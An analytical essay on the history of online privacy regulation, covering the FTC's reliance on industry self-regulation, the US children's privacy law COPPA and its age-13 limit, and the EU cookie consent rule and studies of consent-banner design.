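The change of president then brought a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, who dropped the request in October 2001. "At this time, we need more law enforcement, not more laws," said Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*. He promised to raise spending on privacy work by 50% and proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers could not call. His main evidence against a privacy law was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a recent privacy law for banks, which had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". This was a good argument against laws built on notices, but it did little to justify keeping a system that consisted almost entirely of them.

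His speech can't be the whole explanation, since the FTC only advises Congress on legislation. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reported that dozens of privacy bills were pending, and that the effort to pass even the most basic ones had begun to slow before his speech and the attacks of 11 September.

That timing also limits how much the attacks can explain. Swire, a former privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, told the Senate in *The Need for Privacy Protections* (2012) that online privacy became less prominent after 2000, especially once the attacks had turned attention to using data against terrorism. The attacks probably helped keep privacy off the agenda after it had started to lose prominence.

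The evidence that the dot-com crash played a part is stronger, though still indirect. By the Internet Advertising Bureau's count, online advertising revenue fell from about $8.1 billion in 2000 to $6.0 billion in 2002. Muris cited the Internet's slowing growth as a reason to study the costs of a law first. Four years before his remarks, during the boom, the White House had also argued against regulation, in that case because the Internet was changing at "break-neck speed".

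There is more evidence that industry spent money on lobbying than that the lobbying had an effect. One industry group, the Privacy Leadership Initiative, reportedly planned to spend $30 to $40 million promoting self-regulation as an alternative to a law. A study circulating in 2001 estimated that new privacy laws would cost up to $30 billion, and EPIC objected that such studies ignored the sales lost when customers distrust companies. Yet none of the business witnesses at the 2000 hearing urged senators to do nothing. Swire thinks the Initiative's sponsors stopped after about two years because political attention had faded, which suggests that they no longer faced much of a threat.

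### Punishing broken promises

Without a privacy law, the FTC relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company breaks its own privacy policy, the FTC can treat the policy as a false statement to customers and sue the company or, more often, negotiate a settlement. In July 2000, for example, the agency sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, over its promise never to share customers' information. The FTC can also use the ban on unfair practices against harms that no promise covers, but for years it used that ban less often in privacy cases than the ban on deceptive ones.

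DoubleClick's case shows that deception law does not stop a company from using data in ways it discloses. Pinsent Masons' *FTC drops privacy investigation of DoubleClick* reported that the FTC closed its investigation in January 2001 after its staff found no sign that the company had used identifiable information in ways its privacy policy did not disclose. DoubleClick then resumed considering how to combine the two sets of data, according to Chief Marketer's *An Urge to Merge*. In 2002 it settled the private lawsuits for $1.8 million.

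FTC Commissioner Mozelle Thompson saw a perverse incentive for companies to promise as little as possible. The FTC could pursue companies that broke their promises but not those that made none, so a careful lawyer would write a privacy policy that permitted almost everything.

In 2012 the FTC penalised Google $22.5 million for misrepresenting its tracking to users of Apple's Safari browser, which broke an earlier settlement. Google had told them that Safari's default settings would keep them out of DoubleClick's tracking, then placed the cookies anyway. If Google had said nothing to Safari users, the FTC would have found it much harder to punish the company for the same cookies.

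Some advocates of restraint think this is enough. Berin Szoka of the think tank TechFreedom told the Senate in 2012 that the country already had a baseline privacy law in Section 5. Section 5 is flexible, since the same few words covered cookies, phones and later technologies. But it lets the company that profits from the data choose the default.

### What became of the industry's promises

The FTC had warned about drop-outs, and by 2002 the NAI had only two members. The World Privacy Forum blames the end of political pressure and, in evidence reproduced by Swire, says that audits and enforcement lapsed too. A senior person who had worked with the NAI told Swire that the cause was the collapse of the online advertising market. Both could explain the loss of members, since bankrupt companies leave no matter what regulators do. But the crash doesn't explain why the NAI updated its standards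 only in 2008, years after advertising had recovered, when the FTC became interested again.

In December 2007 the FTC allowed Google to buy DoubleClick, treating the purchase as a competition question, and on the same day proposed new principles for behavioural advertising, which were also voluntary. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that merger law has to consider a deal's future effects. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Google had changed its privacy policy so that it could combine DoubleClick's browsing records with the names in people's Google accounts. Existing users had to agree, but for new accounts the setting was on by default. Much the same combination had earlier cost O'Connor's company a fifth of its share price, but this time there was little protest.

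Self-regulation did make posting privacy policies a lasting practice. Swire points out that the share of commercial sites with one rose from 12% to 90% within three years, with no general law requiring it. A 2003 California statute helped sustain the practice. In his account, voluntary schemes faded unless government stayed involved. But the policies did little to reduce tracking. He cites a 2012 study by Chris Hoofnagle in which 21 of the 100 most popular websites each placed at least 100 cookies on a visitor's computer. Third parties had placed 84% of all the cookies the study found.

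### Federal bills and state laws

Congress returned to privacy legislation about once a decade. In 2002 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by Ernest Hollings that required opt-in for sensitive data and opt-out for the rest, but the full Senate never voted on it. Kerry, who had been doubtful in 2000, joined McCain in 2011 to propose a privacy bill of rights, which died in committee. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got furthest, winning approval from a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. It then stalled, largely because Californians did not want a weaker federal law to override their own. Its successor failed in 2024 when the same committee cancelled the vote. As of December 2026 the United States still has no general federal privacy law, and the disputes over pre-emption, private lawsuits and consent that ITIF describes remain unsettled.

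In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, required Internet providers to get opt-in consent before using customers' browsing histories for advertising. Congress repealed the rule within six months, before it took effect. The rule came late, protected privacy by default, and would have hurt large, well-organised companies. Its repeal counts against any general claim that rules are hard to remove, though this one had no time to become entrenched because nobody had yet had to follow it.

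States passed privacy laws instead. California passed the first comprehensive one in 2018, under pressure from a ballot initiative that would have been harder to amend. Twelve states had such laws when MediaPost published *Privacy Self-Regulation Not Working, FTC Consumer Protection Head Says*. By January 2026, they were in force in 19 states, or 20 counting Florida's narrower law. Most require opt-in consent for sensitive data but let companies use ordinary browsing records for advertising until people object. Some also require companies to honour an automatic opt-out signal. The main default is therefore still opt-out, as the NAI chose in 2000. Reuters reported in 2021 that the senator who introduced Virginia's law, a model for several other states, had received the draft from an Amazon lobbyist.

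This record supports Claim 1 only in part. Legislators in about twenty states did act, though late, which would be surprising if the industry had become impossible to regulate. But they have mostly left the default unchanged, and changing it is the one measure that would cost the industry a great deal.

### Whether restraint helped the industry

Advocates of light regulation can point out that the American Internet industry grew faster and larger than any other country's. Online advertising revenue rose fifteenfold in the three years to 1999, without a general privacy law. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the legal scholar Anupam Chander compares the United States with Europe, Japan and South Korea and attributes American success partly to the legal choices of the 1990s, including weak privacy rules. Swindle could also point to small websites that had stopped serving children to avoid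 the cost of complying with the new children's privacy law.

Privacy was only one of many differences. American companies also had a huge market with one language, plenty of venture capital, and legal protection from liability for what their users posted, which Chander himself stresses. Online advertising revenue fell by a quarter between 2000 and 2002, even as the threat of a privacy law faded, so other forces mattered more in the short run.

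Samuel Levine, the FTC's head of consumer protection under President Biden, judged the results differently. He called the choice of self-regulation a mistake and cited a survey in which 81% of Americans felt they had little or no control over the data companies collected. He also argued that AI companies were now building on data that the policy had let them hoard. The survey points to a harm that revenue doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that the law the FTC wanted would have prevented that harm. A compulsory opt-out would have left tracking on for most people, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the industry from growing.

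## The US children's privacy law of 1998

Congress passed one binding privacy law while leaving the rest of the web to regulate itself. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 made data collection opt-in for children under 13. Websites aimed at children must get a parent's permission before collecting their personal information, and companies that break the rule face fines. The law took effect in April 2000, four years before Facebook and seven before the iPhone, so it was early for social networks and phone apps. It came later in the growth of companies that were already selling to teenagers online in 1998, and they had time to object.

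### How the line came to be 13

Edward Markey, then a Massachusetts congressman, tried to put privacy rights for everyone into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but opponents took them out. He then looked for a chance to "at least put a privacy bill of rights on the books for children", as he told the Wall Street Journal for *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon, 2019). His chance came in 1998, when the FTC surveyed more than 200 children's websites and found that very few posted a privacy policy or asked parents for consent. Congress passed COPPA by a wide margin that year.

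Children were an easier case politically because the usual defence of notice and choice, that users can read a policy and go elsewhere, did not apply to a seven-year-old. Also, few large companies probably depended on websites for small children. This second reason is an inference, but it fits the dispute over the age limit. Markey's first draft covered everyone under 16, and e-commerce companies objected to losing a lucrative market. Civil liberties groups also objected, because teenagers who needed a parent's permission might not look for information about birth control, abortion or abuse at home.

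Congress set the age limit at 13. Lee Peeler, an FTC official who helped write the law, told Jargon that regulators of advertising to children had used "under 12" as a rule of thumb since the 1970s. But *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) found the details of the choice unclear. Markey said of the limit, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then." Waiting for better evidence would not have changed his mind, which counts a little against the claim that delay produces better-informed rules (Claim 3).

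### Parental consent and "actual knowledge"

The duties apply to services directed to children and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), these services must notify parents and get their "verifiable" consent before they collect, use or disclose the information. Parents can inspect the data a company holds on their child, have it deleted and stop further collection. A company may not require a child to disclose more data than is reasonably needed to take part in a game or contest.

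Suppose an 11-year-old wants to join a cartoon games site. The site has to contact her parent and check that the person giving consent is an adult, often by asking for a credit card. If she wants to join a general social network, the network asks for her date of birth and turns her away if she answers truthfully. If she claims to be 13, the network lets her in and handles her data as an adult's. COPPA does not apply because the network has no actual knowledge of her age.

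Facebook worked this way. Some other services avoided the problem by not asking users' ages at all, according to the Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong*. The incentive resembles the one that FTC Commissioner Mozelle Thompson saw in deception law, where the safest company is the one that promises least. Under COPPA, a general service is safest if it knows little about its users' ages. (Thompson later joined Facebook's advisory board, and in 2011 he defended the company by saying that it removed 20,000 underage users a day.)

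### What the FTC could update

Congress wrote the age and the knowledge standard into the statute, so only Congress can change them. It left other matters to the FTC. For example, the statute lists names, addresses and telephone numbers as personal information, and lets the agency add other identifiers that can be used to contact a specific person.

The FTC used this power in 2013 to add photographs, precise location and any "persistent identifier" that can recognise a user over time and across different websites, such as a number held in a cookie. Until then, an advertising network could follow a child under a number like 7f3a91 as long as it did not attach a name. Under the new rule, the network needed a parent's consent to use even the number alone for behavioural advertising. The change was controversial, and the Mercatus Center's *Protecting Children Online* notes that the think tank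 TechFreedom thought it went beyond COPPA's original goals.

Free websites can rarely justify the cost of verifying parents. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *COPPAcalypse?* that the rule therefore works as a ban on personalised advertising on free services for children. An agency rule was enough to give American children a protection from tracking that Congress has never given adults.

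The next update took almost six years. The FTC opened a review in July 2019 and received more than 175,000 comments, but it did not propose amendments until January 2024. It published the final version in April 2025 and gave most companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. The amendments add fingerprints and other biometric identifiers to the list of personal information and tighten the rules on data security and retention. Companies also need separate consent for disclosures that are not integral to the service, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finally Publishes Amended COPPA Rule*. The FTC declined to require stronger age checks because it lacked evidence about their benefits and burdens.

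The FTC can relax its rules as well as tighten them. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* reports that in February 2026 the agency announced it would limit enforcement against companies that, in order to verify age, collect children's data without consent. The exception may be sensible, since companies can hardly check ages without collecting something, but Congress did not vote on it.

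### Attempts to raise the age

Markey, now a senator, has tried repeatedly to extend the law to teenagers. He introduced one bill with the Republican Josh Hawley in 2019. On 5 March 2026 the Senate passed a later version, known as COPPA 2.0, by unanimous consent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of the bill, says it would cover people aged 13 to 16, let them exercise most of the rights themselves, and ban collecting their data for individually targeted advertising. It would also replace the "actual knowledge" test with a broader one that includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", so a platform full of school-related content would find it harder to claim not to know that minors use it.

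A House committee put off its own version the same day. That version kept the "actual knowledge" standard for smaller companies but made large platforms responsible if they wilfully disregarded signs that a user was young, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). On 29 June the House passed a wider package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, with some privacy protections for minors added. Several senators preferred a stricter bill on platform design, and on 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals that were expected to clash with the House package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reported in late August that the bills awaited possible action in the autumn. In early December the two chambers had apparently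 still not agreed, and the law's age limit was still 13.

Opponents of a higher age have serious arguments. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that under the House bill platforms would probably turn to driving licences, passports and facial scans to find out who is a teenager. That would mean collecting more data about everyone. Some teenagers also still need information they cannot ask their parents about, which was the civil liberties groups' objection in 1998.

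### Parents who helped their children lie

In July 2011 boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Each parent answered questions about one child, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the national population. According to their parents, 19% of the 10-year-olds had a Facebook account, as did 32% of the 11-year-olds and 55% of the 12-year-olds.

Most of these parents knew that their child had joined before turning 13, and 68% of those who knew had helped to create the account, which meant helping the child to give a false age. Nine in ten of the parents who helped an underage child join knew that Facebook had a minimum age. When asked why the minimum existed, parents in the survey commonly mentioned adult content or sexual predators, and only two mentioned privacy. COPPA was supposed to give parents control over their children's data, but many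 parents got around Facebook's age limit without realising that it had anything to do with data.

boyd and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should avoid privacy rules based on age. Their survey supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. It came from an online panel that people had chosen to join, and it could not show how many children would have used Facebook without COPPA. The age limit may have kept some out. In a separate survey from the same year that the paper cites, 45% of 12-year-olds who used the Internet were on a social network, against 82% of 13-year-olds. European researchers had also found that more children under 13 used social networks in countries where the leading network had no age limit. And when boyd and colleagues asked parents to choose, 57% preferred restrictions on collecting children's data even if that kept children off social networks altogether.

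### Children's videos after the YouTube settlement

YouTube said its users were at least 13, but its sales staff told toy companies that it reached younger children. One presentation quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement Against Google* called YouTube "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels". This helped the FTC argue that the company had actual knowledge, though officials stressed that in court they would have had to prove it for each channel. Google settled in September 2019 for $170 million. From January 2020, YouTube required creators to label videos made for children and stopped personalising the advertisements on those videos.

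Johnson and colleagues studied data from July 2018 to December 2020 on 5,066 leading American channels. They compared the change at children's channels with the change at general-audience channels, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out. In the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, children's channels' output fell by 18% relative to general-audience channels, and their views fell by 20%. The share of original material fell by 9%, and creators wrote their own captions 28% less often. Small channels lost the most views in the working paper, with a 35.6% fall for the quarter of children's channels with the fewest subscribers and no significant change for the largest quarter.

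These losses are substantial, and lost income is the most likely explanation. For some creators who had tried turning off personalised advertising before the settlement, advertising prices fell by 60 to 90%. But YouTube also removed comments, notifications and personalised recommendations from children's videos, possibly going further than COPPA required, and the study cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the advertising change. The comparison may also overstate the losses, because viewers and creators who left children's videos could have moved to the general channels used as the benchmark. Johnson and colleagues did not estimate the value of the privacy children gained, and they acknowledge that watching less YouTube might be good for some children.

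The settlement fits poorly with the claim that unregulated practices become too costly to change (Claim 1). YouTube took 23% of the world's spending on digital advertising to children in 2019, but Google ended personalised advertising on children's videos worldwide within four months. Small creators bore much of the cost. Google could afford the concession because most of its advertising is for adults, so the case doesn't show that ending tracking for everyone would have been as easy. It does show that an old statute can help regulators change an established practice, because the FTC could act against Google without first persuading Congress to pass a law over the company's objections.

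### A success, a partial success or a bad norm

One argument that COPPA succeeded is that it lets the FTC penalise the tracking itself on children's sites, whereas with adults the FTC mostly has to find that a company broke a promise. The FTC has continued to use this power since the YouTube case, for instance in a $10 million settlement with Disney over mislabelled videos. A year after the law was enacted, the Center for Media Education found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children, though the group had pushed the FTC to investigate such sites. This evidence supports the claim that defaults and enforcement matter more than dates (Claim 4), but doesn't prove it, since COPPA also came earlier than most privacy laws.

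COPPA's age limit of 13 has arguably become a bad norm. Jargon cites Harvard researchers who found that parents across the United States mistook the limit for a safety rating. Companies also applied it in countries where COPPA had no force. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the law had led "millions of kids" to lie about their age, and those children lose the protections COPPA would have given them. Teenagers count as adults for most privacy purposes, but COPPA is probably not to blame for that. Congress had rejected general privacy rights two years before COPPA and has passed none since, so without the law younger children would probably have had no federal protection either.

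The evidence best supports calling COPPA a partial success. The law changed how companies treat children on services made for children, but it also somewhat reduced the supply of those services, and it did much less for children on other services.

COPPA is also the best support so far for the claim that early rules persist even when they are bad (Claim 2), though only parts of the law support it. The knowledge standard meets the definition of an entrenched rule, at least by 2026, when the Senate voted unanimously to replace it and leading House members proposed to replace it for large platforms. The age of 13 is a less clear case because many people still defend it. The flaw that proved hardest to remove was an exemption that benefited companies, whereas advocates of waiting usually worry that early rules will burden companies long after anyone wants them to.

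The list of protected data, which Congress had let the FTC extend, kept up better with the industry. Letting the FTC change the age cutoff would not necessarily have improved it, though. Whether a 14-year-old needs a parent's permission to read about contraception is a political choice, and many people would not want the FTC's five commissioners to make it. The knowledge standard is a stronger candidate for delegation, because a company's ability to tell how old its users are depends on technology that has changed greatly since 1998.

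## The EU cookie rule and consent banners

The European Union requires websites to get users' consent before storing or reading any cookie that the service does not strictly need. The requirement is a single paragraph, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a law on privacy in electronic communications. The EU adopted it in 2002 as an opt-out rule and made it opt-in in 2009. Websites across Europe put up consent banners to comply, although the paragraph does not mention banners.

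### How consent entered the directive

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have to agree on a text. Tomíšek (2023), in *Cookies and EU Law*, traced Article 5(3) through this process. The Commission's draft of 2000 had nothing on cookies. Parliament added a requirement of "prior, explicit consent", and advertisers and other businesses objected strongly. In January 2002, apparently in response, the Council replaced consent with a duty to tell users the purpose of a cookie and let them refuse it. That version, which the law firm CMS describes as an opt-out approach, became law in July.

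The move to opt-in probably had more to do with copy-protection software on music CDs than with advertising. The record company Sony BMG had sold discs that secretly installed this software on customers' computers, leaving the computers more exposed to attack. Article 5(3) did not cover this because no communications service was involved, so the Commission proposed widening it in 2007. Parliament used that proposal to bring back a consent requirement. Its September 2008 version counted browser settings as prior consent, and the Commission rejected it. In May 2009 Parliament passed the requirement again without the words about browsers. The Commission and the Council accepted it, according to Tomíšek, "without specific justification".

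The amended paragraph allows a company to store or read information on someone's device only after that person has received clear information and consented. It exempts anything needed to transmit a message or strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The exemption therefore covers a shop's basket cookie but not an advertising network's identifier.

### Browser settings as a form of consent

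Parliament had dropped the words about browsers from the article, but similar words remained in recital 66, one of the introductory passages that explain a directive's aims. Users could express consent through their browser's settings "where it is technically possible and effective". This was attractive because browsers already had cookie controls, and one setting could have replaced a separate question on every site.

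IAB Europe, which represents online advertisers, and the European Publishers' Council also said that sites could rely on browser controls, as OUT-LAW News reported. IAB Europe's vice president, Kimon Zorbas, thought the directive essentially kept the opt-out system because it did not contain the phrase "opt-in", according to ClickZ's *Browser Settings Satisfy New EU Cookie Law, says IAB*. Thirteen governments agreed, declaring just before the final vote that the new wording was not meant to change the existing rule and that users could exercise consent as a right to refuse.

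A legal commentary on Mondaq (2009) pointed out that most browsers accepted cookies by default, which made it unclear whether a browser setting could count as consent. DoubleClick had predicted in 1997 that hardly anyone would change the setting. If that was right, the industry's reading that the setting counted as consent would have let tracking continue for nearly everyone under a law that required consent.

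### National laws and the Planet49 judgment

EU countries had until 25 May 2011 to put the directive into national law. When the digital rights group Open Rights Group wrote *Cookie Directive*, only Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom had notified the Commission of their laws. A commentator for SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, had called the compromise "a horrible fudge" and expected countries to follow their existing habits. A draft in the French Senate seemed likely to require users to accept cookies actively and did not mention browsers, while more liberal countries could treat a browser set to accept cookies as sufficient consent.

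National laws diverged. Some countries required clear consent beforehand, and others let sites infer it from a visitor's behaviour or settings. Germany kept an older statute that allowed companies to build advertising profiles under a pseudonym until the user objected.

The German statute led to the case that settled the question. In 2013 the company Planet49 ran an online prize draw whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies for tracking players and advertising to them. A federation of German consumer organisations sued. On 1 October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a ticked box alone is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person noticed it. The ruling applied whether or not the cookies held personal data. The court also required sites to tell users how long cookies would last and whether other companies could read them.

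Tomíšek reads the law as now requiring an informed and active step, such as a click, so neither a pre-ticked box nor a browser's default setting counts as consent. It took ten years to establish that the 2009 rule required users to opt in.

### From a paragraph to a banner

The woman who looked at running shoes now opens a European news site. The advertising company whose code is on the page needs her consent before it reads her identifier, 7f3a91, but she has never heard of the company and will never visit its website. Her browser could ask her, but the directive places no duty on browser makers. The news site therefore has to ask before the company reads the identifier, so it shows the question over the page as soon as she arrives. A commentary on Mondaq had predicted that sites would need a pop-up or a landing page.

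A visitor's answer applies only to the site where she gave it. The next site works with other companies, so it has to ask again. Sites usually record her answer in a cookie, so if she clears her cookies to protect her privacy, they ask her again. The directive also sets no minimum wait before a site may ask again after she refuses.

The site then has to tell the visitor what she is agreeing to. Firms called consent management platforms sell software for this, and the advertising industry built a common framework that lists up to 400 companies and passes her answer on to them. The directive lets the site choose the layout, and the site earns more if she says yes.

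Banners spread further when the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, introduced a stricter definition of consent in May 2018. The share of popular European websites showing a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% after the change, according to earlier research cited in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019).

### Experiments on banner design

Utz and colleagues first examined 1,000 consent notices collected in August 2018. About 86% offered only a button to confirm, and 57% used design features, such as a brightly coloured button, to steer people towards accepting. The researchers then showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over four months.

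A notice's position alone greatly affected how many visitors responded to it. In the test of six positions, 37.1% responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, where it covered the text, but only 2.9% responded to a bar at the top. Ticking the boxes in advance had an even larger effect. When a notice listed categories of cookies or individual companies with every box already ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did.

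One shopping website might be unusual, so the researchers compared their results with about 3 million records from some 2,000 sites that used Cookiebot, a consent management platform. The table covers people who answered a notice with categories, but leaves out those who accepted only some of the categories.

| Boxes at the start | Accepted everything, German shop | Accepted everything, Cookiebot sites |
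|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| Ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

In September 2019, just before the Planet49 ruling, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK and found 680 that used one of the five leading consent platforms (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020). They checked these sites for three basic legal requirements: an explicit act of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8% met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere. Where sites listed the companies that would receive data, the median was 315, and reading their descriptions would have taken about half an hour.

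They also tested designs on 40 people in the United States, using a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the companies on the first page lowered it by 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page made no difference to acceptance, though people ignored the non-blocking kind far more often. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the participants were few, young and mostly university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list.

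The best recent evidence comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). The researchers recruited American users to install a Chrome extension that showed one of six banners at random as they visited thousands of websites over a week. Where it could, the extension carried out each choice on the real site, so the answers had consequences. With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the sites the researchers assigned and 61% of the sites they visited on their own. Hiding the option to reject reduced rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 points on the others. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had little effect.

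Closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. More than half of participants (52.2%) thought this meant rejecting cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance. Explicit answers may be the exception on European sites too. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 study of one consent platform in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner.

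### What a click measures

Consent clicks change so much with whether a box starts out ticked that they do not measure a settled preference about tracking. They reflect in large part how the question is designed and how much effort it takes to answer. Of 61 people who told Utz and colleagues why they had clicked, 44 said the notice annoyed them. When the researchers asked 94 people what would happen if they declined, 28 expected to lose access to the site. In the American pop-up experiment, 11 of the 40 participants said their recorded answers did not match their ideal preferences.

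Privacy campaigners can make the opposite mistake. The Austrian group noyb says that manipulative banners get consent rates of up to 90% although only 3 to 10% of users want to be tracked, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. But people who leave five boxes empty may be saving effort, just like people who leave five boxes ticked. When Utz and colleagues offered two equally prominent buttons, more people accepted than declined. The American results with neutral banners are consistent with this.

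Those results also have limits. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) notes that people in an experiment may share more because they expect the researchers to protect their data, and that years of bad banners have trained users to click "accept". The evidence suggests that some people firmly object to tracking, some don't mind it, and a large group doesn't care enough either way to make an extra click. The banner's design largely determines what that last group chooses.

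Banners also take time. Farronato and colleagues measured an average of 7.34 seconds for a neutral one. If every site shows one, someone who visits 53 sites a week and whose time is worth $36 an hour loses about $4 of time a week. They estimated that letting users choose once in their browser would leave them $3.70 a week better off than the best possible banners would, while banning manipulative designs would gain them only about $0.60 a week over current American practice. In a later summary, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimated that browser controls would bring 150% more benefit than banning such designs, a smaller advantage than the earlier figures imply.

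In their model, users also did slightly better with banners that counted closing the banner as a yes than with the European norm, which counts it as a no, because most participants had accepted cookies. This result assumes that participants' clicks are evidence of what they want, and it leaves out any effect that one person's data has on other people. The participants were American, but a later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin 2026) reports that a European survey sample had similar attitudes to privacy and to ways of giving consent.

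### The ePrivacy Regulation that never passed

In January 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the rule with an ePrivacy Regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would have ended the differences between national laws. The draft also set requirements for browsers' cookie settings. Parliament adopted its position within the year and wanted websites to obey a signal sent by the browser. The Council did not agree on its position until February 2021. According to Nouwens and colleagues, much of the lobbying came from ad tech firms that wanted to keep browser settings from becoming legally binding. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal because it no longer expected an agreement.

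Germany created a legal framework for services that manage a person's consent across websites, but the responsible ministry added a regulation that let sites ignore the services' signals. By June 2026 the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one such service, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026).

### Article 88b and the Digital Omnibus

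On 19 November 2025 the Commission tried again to reform the cookie rule, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. A new Article 88a would move the rule into the GDPR. It would also require sites to let users refuse with one click and to wait six months after a refusal before asking again. The package's AI part, which delayed some duties under the AI Act, became law separately in July 2026.

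Article 88b went further and would have required sites to accept a privacy signal, a message that a browser or device automatically sends with the user's tracking preference. Browsers had offered one called Do Not Track for years, but advertisers had ignored it, which Article 88b would have prohibited. Users could still have made different choices for different sites and purposes. Websites would have had two years to comply, and the larger browser makers four. The Commission exempted news media to protect their advertising income.

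The EU's data protection authorities supported the signal in February 2026. The privacy group EDRi objected to the wider package, arguing in *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) that the Commission was creating two overlapping sets of cookie rules with an unclear boundary between them.

National governments removed Article 88b from the Council's compromise text of 18 June 2026. According to noyb, Germany, France and Poland had pushed for the removal. In September, 19 organisations, including consumer groups, digital rights groups and the advertising firm Kobler, asked the EU institutions to restore the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* that they considered it the only simplification in the package that would benefit ordinary people.

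The Council settled its position on 21 October without it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the governments also struck out Article 88a, so the cookie rule would stay in the ePrivacy Directive. Their text lists six purposes that need no consent, including limiting how often a person sees an advertisement and measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page's content. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. People would see fewer banners, but every site would still need one for behavioural advertising.

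None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

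### Who defended the banners

Advertisers, publishers and several governments defended consent banners in 2026 because they thought the replacement would be worse, though few people argue that banners are a good way to ask for consent.

The main argument was that businesses would lose money. In a study written for Google, Implement Consulting Group estimated that a choice in the browser would cut consent rates by 60 to 65% and cost European businesses €40 to €50 billion a year in sales won through advertising. Advertisers would have to place more advertisements based on the content of the page, which the group considered much less efficient, and they would find it harder to tell which ones worked. The estimate drew on Apple's requirement that iPhone apps ask before tracking people. One study of seven EU markets had found that the requirement reduced the trackable share of traffic by about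 45 percentage points.

noyb replied that the study assumed a central switch for turning off all advertising, which the Commission had never proposed. The figure is also not a net loss to the economy, since customers who don't see an advertisement may buy from someone else. And if well over half of all consent would disappear once people could refuse everywhere at once, then much of today's consent is weak. A defender of banners could answer that a single refusal is just as crude, because it also covers sites whose income the user would have been glad to support.

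Publishers have a stronger case than Google. A newspaper pays for its articles and can reasonably want to ask its own readers how they will help fund them. With a browser setting, another company words the question, and the reader may answer it without thinking of the newspaper. Large platforms have plenty of data from their own users, so they would probably lose less than small publishers. PYMNTS reports a related worry that the Commission's exemption for audience measurement would favour large platforms, because it covers only measurement that a site does for itself and small publishers use independent services. The exemption for news media in Article 88b would have addressed part of the publishers' concern, but the Council deleted the article.

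Advertisers had also complained since at least 2009 that the rule covered routine functions. ClickZ's *Europe Continues to Grapple With Messy Cookie Law Situation* mentioned two of them, limiting how often an ad is repeated and reporting on campaigns. The Council's new exemptions would partly meet this complaint.

In 2009 the industry's trade bodies wanted browser settings to count as consent, but in 2026 much of the industry fought a law that would have made those settings binding. The main difference is that browsers accepted cookies by default in 2009, whereas after the Planet49 ruling a browser signal would have required users to actively agree.

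### A late rule with a badly placed question

The EU cookie rule came after online advertising was established. Advertising networks were operating in 1996, and by 2001 the industry was organised enough to help get the consent requirement removed from the first version of the rule. When the EU restored the requirement in 2009, Google already owned DoubleClick. Consent banners are therefore a poor example for people who warn against regulating a young industry.

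The drafting was careless. Legislators adopted a consent requirement without giving reasons, in an amendment that was originally about music CDs, while thirteen governments insisted that it changed nothing. More time had not made legislators more careful, even though RFC 2109 had recognized twelve years earlier how much the browser's default mattered. This counts against the claim that waiting produces better-informed rules (Claim 3).

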